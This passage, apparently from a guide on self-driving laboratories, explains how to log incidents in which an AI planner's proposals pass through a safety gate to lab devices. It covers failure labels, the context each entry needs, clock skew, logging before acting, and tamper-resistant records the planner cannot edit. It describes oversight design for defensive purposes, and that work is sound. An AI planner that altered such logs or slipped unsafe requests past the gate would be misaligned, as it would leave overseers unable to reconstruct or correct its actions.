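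| Device's reply | Accepted | None | Accepted |
| Independent temperature reading | 80 °C | 22 °C | 80 °C |

If a database stored only the final temperature, the bad proposal and the device fault would look identical. The bad proposal also involves a second failure, because the gate should have refused it. Zhang and colleagues would label the episode by the first event that prevented normal completion, in this case the model's request, and add secondary labels for later faults. They ask testers to report missed detections separately but have no label for a gate that allows an unsafe request, so a laboratory should add one.

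Each entry needs enough context for someone to check the decision later:

- the versions of the model, prompt, safety rules and campaign limits
- the data that the planner and the gate each had, with units, timestamps and any warning that a reading was missing or old
- the exact request, the gate's reason and the raw messages to and from the device
- every approval, override and physical intervention, with the person's name
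- the difference between the clocks of the computers involved

Clock differences can reverse the apparent order of events. If the heater's clock is 40 seconds slow, the log may show that the heater switched off before the vial overheated, when it actually switched off afterwards.

The log should also include work that people do by hand. Liu and colleagues leave for future work a single log that covers sample preparation, instrument use, planner choices and human interventions. Such a log might have shown why two wells on the Toronto plate gave no usable data.

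In Zhang and colleagues' design, the software sends a command only after it has saved the proposal and the gate's decision. This prevents unrecorded actions, but it also halts new work when the log fails. The software must still be able to stop a heater when that happens.

An incident log is of little use if someone can change it undetected. *Safe-SDL* calls for cryptographically signed records in storage that nobody can alter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their current software only adds entries in normal use, and that it would need further controls to stop a privileged user from changing them. The planner should have no permission to edit the log.

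A laboratory can test its log with the same planted faults. After a trial, it gives the log to someone who was not there and asks which fault occurred, when it began and which layer responded. If that person can't tell a lost message from a duplicate command, the log lacks information that a real investigation would need.
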